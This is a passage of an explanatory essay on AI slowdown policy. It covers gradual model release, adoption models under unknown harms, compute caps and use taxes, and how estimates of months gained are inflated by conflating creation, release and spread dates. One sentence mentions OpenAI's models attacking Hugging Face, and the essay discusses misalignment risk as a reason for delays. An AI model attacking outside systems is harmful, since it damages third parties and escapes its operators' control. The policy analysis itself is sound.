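Both views may be right about different parts of the economy. Software firms can adopt a new model in days, and in October engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that econlab could assign to a department. Hospitals and courts need permission to adopt one from people who have good reasons to be slow.

The disagreement affects how much a delay would help. If reorganisation is the bottleneck, releasing a model six months late will make little difference to a firm that needs ten years to change how it works. If Aschenbrenner is right, delaying the first system that can start work without such changes could give people time to adjust that slow adoption would no longer provide.

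### Releasing models gradually

OpenAI has long defended gradual release. In a 2023 essay, Sam Altman argued for releasing increasingly capable systems in small steps, so that people and institutions can learn from each one while the stakes are lower. If a laboratory withholds its models while it keeps improving them, the public later has to adjust to several steps at once.

However, releases can follow one another too quickly for anyone to learn from them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They add that major disruption of the labour market could cause instability that is harder to manage than the first stages of automation would have been.

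Which side is right depends partly on whether bigger changes take longer to adjust to. Suppose a better model is ready every three months, and an exam board needs a year to revise its papers whatever the size of the change. With gradual release, the board finishes adjusting to the first model as the fifth comes out. If developers released only one model a year, the board would have just enough time to adjust to each.

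Now suppose an office worker needs three months to adjust to each step, or a year for all four. With gradual release, the worker has adjusted to the fourth model by month 12, three months after it appears. If the developer holds everything back until the fourth model is ready in month 9, the worker finishes adjusting in month 21. Gradual release therefore probably suits people who learn by using the tools, while exam boards and legislatures may do better with fewer, larger steps.

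A developer can warn both groups without releasing a model to the public, by describing what the model does and letting officials try it, as Anthropic did with selected partners for Mythos. The history of smoking suggests, however, that a warning alone may not achieve much.

### Gradual adoption while the harms are unknown

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. In their model, every sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. If that happens, each sector using it suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, because more capable systems do more harm when misused.

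Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would strike if so (λ), the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (η), and what the sector would lose in that case. δ measures the damage, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

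In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the affected sectors are then stuck. After 20 quiet years the 20% has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Putting their numbers into the formula gives the stages in between:

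| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption of a faster-growing technology should start sooner but finish later. Faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner in sectors with smaller potential damages. In the most vulnerable sectors, where the damage would exceed what the technology produces, it is a reason to wait. The damage would grow faster too, so these sectors have more to fear from being unable to stop using the technology. So much of the benefit also lies in the distant future that a few years' delay gives up little of it.

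In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If regulators know too little to set these taxes, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

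The waiting times should not be taken literally. If the initial chance of disaster is 2% instead of 20%, the slower technology should reach every sector in about 14 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the inputs are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. That assumption rules out the main argument for gradual release. If some harms appear only in use, an economy that waits 18 years before its first sector adopts the technology would learn nothing for much of that time. They suggest that trying it in a few sectors first might then be worthwhile.

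*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) accounts for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend capping how much a company may scale up its technology in each period, with regulators adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when regulators don't know what the company knows or wants. The proof does not establish how high the cap should be or who should set it. Less than two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they also judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

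### A tax on use and a limit on research

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so slowing its use does not slow its development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) proposes one instrument for slowing use and another for slowing development.

The first would limit how much computing power each AI company could use per year for all its research and development. A tax would rise as the company neared its cap, and any single training run would have a separate cap. Calero targets all research because it uses about ten times as much computing as the final training run, though that figure comes mainly from one estimate for one laboratory. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely.

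The second instrument is a tax on AI use that rises with the capability of the model. Calero assumes that the most capable models tend to replace workers, while weaker ones mostly help them. If replacement depended on the amount of use instead, Calero would tax all models equally, and if AI replaced no workers, there would be no tax. Such a tax would be hard to justify on present evidence, because only 6% of small-business workers who use AI say they use it to automate work with little human involvement.

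Calero names two serious problems with such a tax: nobody has a good way to rank models by capability, and if the rate is too high, firms will switch to open-weight models that they run themselves. Falling prices can also offset the tax. According to econlab, the average price of AI output fell 21% in one month, so a 25% tax would only have returned it to about its earlier level. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax that is the same for every sector cannot change which sectors adopt AI first. Schools and courts would therefore need their own rules.

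The tax might slow training as well as use because, as Calero notes, it cuts the revenue that helps pay for research. At first, though, it could speed up training by freeing chips, as holding back a model can. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, half serving customers and half used for research, and the tax cuts customers' use by a fifth. That frees 10,000 chips, so research can grow by 20% at once. The following year, the developer makes a fifth less profit from its customers. If customer profits would have paid for half of its research, and investors don't make up the difference, research shrinks by 10%.

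With the research cap in place, the tax may have no effect on training. If the developer could afford 60,000 chips for research without the tax and 54,000 with it, but the cap allows only 40,000, it uses 40,000 either way. The cap also stops the developer from moving the freed chips into research. Under a tax without a cap, the developer could move them, and its best model would be cheaper for its own researchers than for anyone else.

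## How mixing the dates inflates estimates of time gained

Most plans for slowing AI combine several measures. Calero's, for example, combines a limit on research with a tax on use. A single estimate for the whole plan, such as "nine months gained", is often too high because it may add together delays to creation, delays to release, and delays that affect only one company's schedule.

### Where the extra months come from

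The simplest error is to count the length of a pause as the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months, even while it pauses. If quadrupling its computing power doubles the speed of its research, which is an example Gan uses, research speed doubles every year. Suppose the laboratory stops capabilities research for P months and then gives it the same share of computing power as before. By Gan's equations, a capability due at month m arrives at month

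12 × log₂(2^(m/12) + 2^(P/12) − 1)

After a 12-month pause, a capability that was just about to appear is 12 months late. One due at month 9 is about eight months late, and one due at month 18 is only about five months late. The delay also depends on how much computing power the laboratory spends on capabilities research after the pause. Gan considers a laboratory that spends an eighth of its computing power on this research instead of half, which is just enough to repeat its original schedule, so every capability arrives 12 months late.

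People also mistake a lag for a delay. Constantin's headline says Anthropic "held Mythos back for four months for safety", but those four months were the whole lag, including ordinary testing. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests a shortage of chips probably influenced the decision too. Three days before it announced Mythos, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with some outside software, partly to save capacity. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to the public before mid-May, safety concerns delayed the release by only a few weeks.

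Delays to different models don't simply add up either. For example, Anthropic's six-week postponement and 14-day wait will not make its next model eight weeks late, because the wait can delay only the model after that one.

Comparing the lengths of delays can be just as misleading. Tech Trenches contrasts the fuss over the six-week postponement with the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos. Anthropic had Mythos throughout those four months, whereas the six-week postponement delays the company's creation of a new model, so the shorter delay may do more to reduce the risk from misalignment.

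Another error is to count one developer's delay as a delay to the whole frontier. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "burning a lead", or slowing down without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. A company with a two-month lead that pauses for a year burns its lead for two months and is out of the race for the other ten, so only the first two months can count towards a delay to the frontier. Carlsmith still sees some value in dropping out, because the company can spend more of its resources on safety research that everyone can use. This is a good argument for a long pause, but the research doesn't make the frontier delay any longer.

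The most serious error is to cite a release delay as time gained against misalignment. Gan separates the danger of running a capable model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, and a release delay prevents neither.

Some estimates even include a delay to capabilities that already exist. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes this problem in models where capability depends on the total computing a company has done so far. Suppose a company has done 100 units, adds 10 a month, and will reach the next capability at 130. That takes three months. If a rule cuts its computing to one unit a month, reaching 130 takes 30 months. A modeller who also cuts the existing 100 units to 10 would get 120 months, as if the company had lost its best model and had to train it again.

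### A worked example

Suppose companies A and B are close to reaching the same capability, and an open-weight developer is further behind. Without any measures, A creates the capability in month 0 and releases it in month 2. B creates it in month 1 and releases it in month 3. The open-weight developer reaches it through its own training and publishes its model in month 6.

Now A delays its training by 1.5 months and then holds the finished model for an extra four months. A new rule also makes the open-weight developer wait three months before publishing. A supporter of these measures might add the three delays together and claim a gain of 8.5 months.

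No date moves by more than three months. B creates the capability in month 1, before A does in month 1.5, so first creation is one month late. First release is also one month late, because B releases its model in month 3, well before A does in month 7.5. The open-weight model comes out in month 9, so spread is three months late.

If B adopts A's measures, it creates the capability in month 2.5 and releases it in month 8.5. A then does both first, so first creation is 1.5 months late and first release is 5.5 months late. Spread is still three months late. The table also includes two variations on this case.

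| | First creation | First general release | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 6 |
| A's measures and the open-weight rule | Month 1 (1 late) | Month 3 (1 late) | Month 9 (3 late) |
| B adopts A's measures too | Month 1.5 (1.5 late) | Month 7.5 (5.5 late) | Month 9 (3 late) |
| As above, but without the open-weight rule | Month 1.5 (1.5 late) | Month 6 (4 late) | Month 6 (on time) |
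| With the rule, but the open-weight developer has to imitate a released model | Month 1.5 (1.5 late) | Month 7.5 (5.5 late) | Month 14.5 (8.5 late) |

The public does get the model 5.5 months later, which matters to a school worried about homework. But the model is created only 1.5 months later, so anyone who uses the 5.5-month figure when discussing misalignment overstates the relevant delay by four months. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger from its models every 2.9 months. At that rate, 5.5 months of such research would reduce the danger by 73%, and 1.5 months by 30%. Gan fitted this rate to other people's judgements, so the percentages are only illustrative. The release hold also keeps A's model in-house for six months before the public gets it, instead of two.

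When both companies take part, the time from first creation to spread grows from 6 months to 7.5, which helps defenders who have early access. But the time from first release to spread shrinks from 4 months to 1.5. A hospital that can't start preparing until the model is released loses more than half its preparation time, even though every date is later. A long hold is therefore much more useful if the developer gives defenders limited access before release.

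The measures also depend on each other. Without the open-weight rule, the open-weight model would come out in month 6, before A's or B's, and would be the first general release. So 1.5 of the 5.5 months of release delay come from a rule meant to slow spread.

The result for spread depends heavily on how the open-weight developer gets the capability. Suppose it can't get there alone and needs four months to imitate a released model. Without any measures, it would still publish in month 6. With the measures, it can't start until A's release in month 7.5. It finishes in month 11.5, waits three months, and publishes in month 14.5.

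Spread is then 8.5 months late, the same sum that was wrong before. Adding the delays works here because each step has to wait for the one before it and none can be skipped, but the total is right only for spread. If the developer could also have reached the capability through its own training in month 10, it would publish in month 13, and spread would be seven months late. Outsiders rarely know enough about a developer to tell which case applies.

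### What published estimates measure

One of the clearest estimates comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a certain capability level, so its figures are for delays to creation. It thinks American restrictions alone could gain "at most a year or so", because China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. The group describes these proposals as the product of about a week's brainstorming, and the figures are its own judgements.

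Two other works use the one-year figure, but neither is independent evidence for it. Gan takes 12 months as the longest acceptable delay, citing the AI Futures Project, and does not model the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader can pause for 12 months before its follower overtakes it, but it assumes a catch-up time of 12 months. Its more informative result is that the catch-up time falls to about 5.7 months after both sides have paused for 24 months, presumably because computing power has kept growing. A leader with a year's margin at the start of an agreement may therefore have only half a year later on.

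Some estimates give a duration or a speed instead of a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for an international agreement that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If this stretched every stage equally, the first capability would arrive on time, one due halfway through would arrive four and a half years late, and the last would arrive nine years late. These figures are for development and don't include how long the public would then wait for each model.

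*Is pausing AI possible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a strict limit on training compute would make AI development two to four times slower. The author also doubts that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. Making development k times slower delays a capability by (k − 1) times the time remaining without the limit. A two-year delay therefore implies that superhuman AI would be two years away without the limit if development became two times slower, or eight months away if it became four times slower. If it is further away than that, the two estimates are consistent only if the limit fails or ends early.

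Other published figures estimate delays that have causes other than policy. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if OpenAI's computing power grew more slowly from about 2028, as the company's spending forecasts imply. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. AI that succeeds at 50% of month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at 80% of them would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

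Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it takes time to turn computing power into a deployed model but leave this out for simplicity, so their dates do not separate creation from release. They also assume that AI cannot greatly speed up research without more chips. Their forecast starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, AI could complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate before OpenAI's growth slows, in which case the slowdown would not delay that capability.

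Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the arrival of the first trillion-dollar computing cluster at about 2035 instead of 2030, because larger clusters take longer to plan and build. Epoch adds that laboratories may still increase the computing power they use for training fivefold each year, so a five-year delay to the cluster doesn't imply a five-year delay to model capabilities.

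None of these estimates includes a separate number of months for general release or spread. Anyone who cites them as time gained against misuse or job losses also has to assume how soon release and spread follow creation.

### When separating the dates goes too far

Separating the dates too strictly can instead make estimates of the time gained too low. If rivals' dates did not depend on the leader, a halt in American development could delay first creation worldwide by at most the American lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. The group estimates a delay of a year because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Treating the two countries as independent would therefore miss four to eight months of delay, about as much as the lead itself.

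A release delay can also slow later models by costing developers revenue. In the worked example, A and B each start selling the new model 5.5 months later than planned. If the lost revenue made their research 10% slower during those months, they would lose about half a month of progress towards the next model. If it made research more than about 27% slower, they would lose more than the 1.5 months they lost by delaying training. A slowdown that large seems unlikely for a company with plenty of money, especially as delaying release may free some chips for research.

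Holding back a model's release could also speed up development. AI Impacts notes that frightening capabilities may lead governments to restrict AI, or make developers less willing to build it, and people are less likely to fear a model they don't know about. A developer can avoid this effect by demonstrating the model without releasing it.

Restrictions on internal use are easy to overlook because they don't necessarily delay the current model's creation or release. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The group expects this rule to slow the creation of later models, an effect that the current model's release date wouldn't show. The effect would be largest if AI would otherwise speed up research dramatically,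 which is also when the danger is greatest.

Limits on training can also delay spread. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models (2025)* notes that a cap on computing may slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that it takes longer before developers can build a dangerous system within the cap. The paper counts how many past innovations would have been possible under different caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is a reason to expect some extra delay to spread, but not a basis for estimating it in months.

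A training delay can also postpone spread by more than its own length if the company uses the time to prevent a theft. The AI Futures Project warns that with current security, China could get superhuman AI right after American companies do. As with lost revenue, this is a good reason to estimate the side effect separately instead of treating a delay to one date as a delay to another.

### Questions for judging an estimate

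A claim that a measure gained some number of months is hard to interpret without knowing which capability it concerns. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% on the same month-long tasks raises the delay from four years to seven. Estimates can vary even more when the claim is about "AI" or "superintelligence".

An estimate of time gained should also specify which date moves and for which actors. A company can truthfully say that it delayed its own model by six weeks, and a newspaper can then report, much less accurately, that the company delayed AI. Claims about spread should likewise name the actors they cover.

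An estimate of time gained also depends on the planned date it uses for comparison. The best evidence of that date would be a schedule the company gave to an outside evaluator before it decided to pause. The law Amodei proposes would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model and when it starts using one internally, according to Mynavi News. Those assessments would give outsiders firmer dates for both events, but couldn't establish when they would have happened without the pause, since the original schedule might have slipped anyway.

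Finally, an estimate should come with a range. Uncertainty about rivals can lower the expected delay as well as make the estimate less precise. In the worked example, suppose only A delays its training, and B is equally likely to create the capability in month 0 or month 2. B's average date is still month 1, and using that date gives a one-month delay in first creation. But if B is ready in month 0, A's delay gains no time, and if B is ready in month 2, it gains 1.5 months. The expected delay is therefore 0.75 months, a quarter less than the estimate based on B's average date.

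A careful claim about these measures might be that if both companies comply, the first model that can break into a well-defended network for under $10,000 will exist about 1.5 months later than their current schedules imply. If only A complies, the delay will be between zero and 1.5 months.
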